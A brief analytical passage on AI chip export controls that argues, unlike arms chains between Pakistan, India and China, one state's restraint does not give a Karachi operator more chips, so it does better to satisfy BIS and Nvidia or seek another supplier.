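Whether export controls spread as arsenals do affects what a third state should do. In an arms chain, Pakistan would gain from anything that persuaded India to build fewer weapons, and India would gain from anything that persuaded China to do the same. Restraint by India or China would not get an operator in Karachi more chips, so the operator would do better to satisfy BIS and Nvidia, or to find another supplier.
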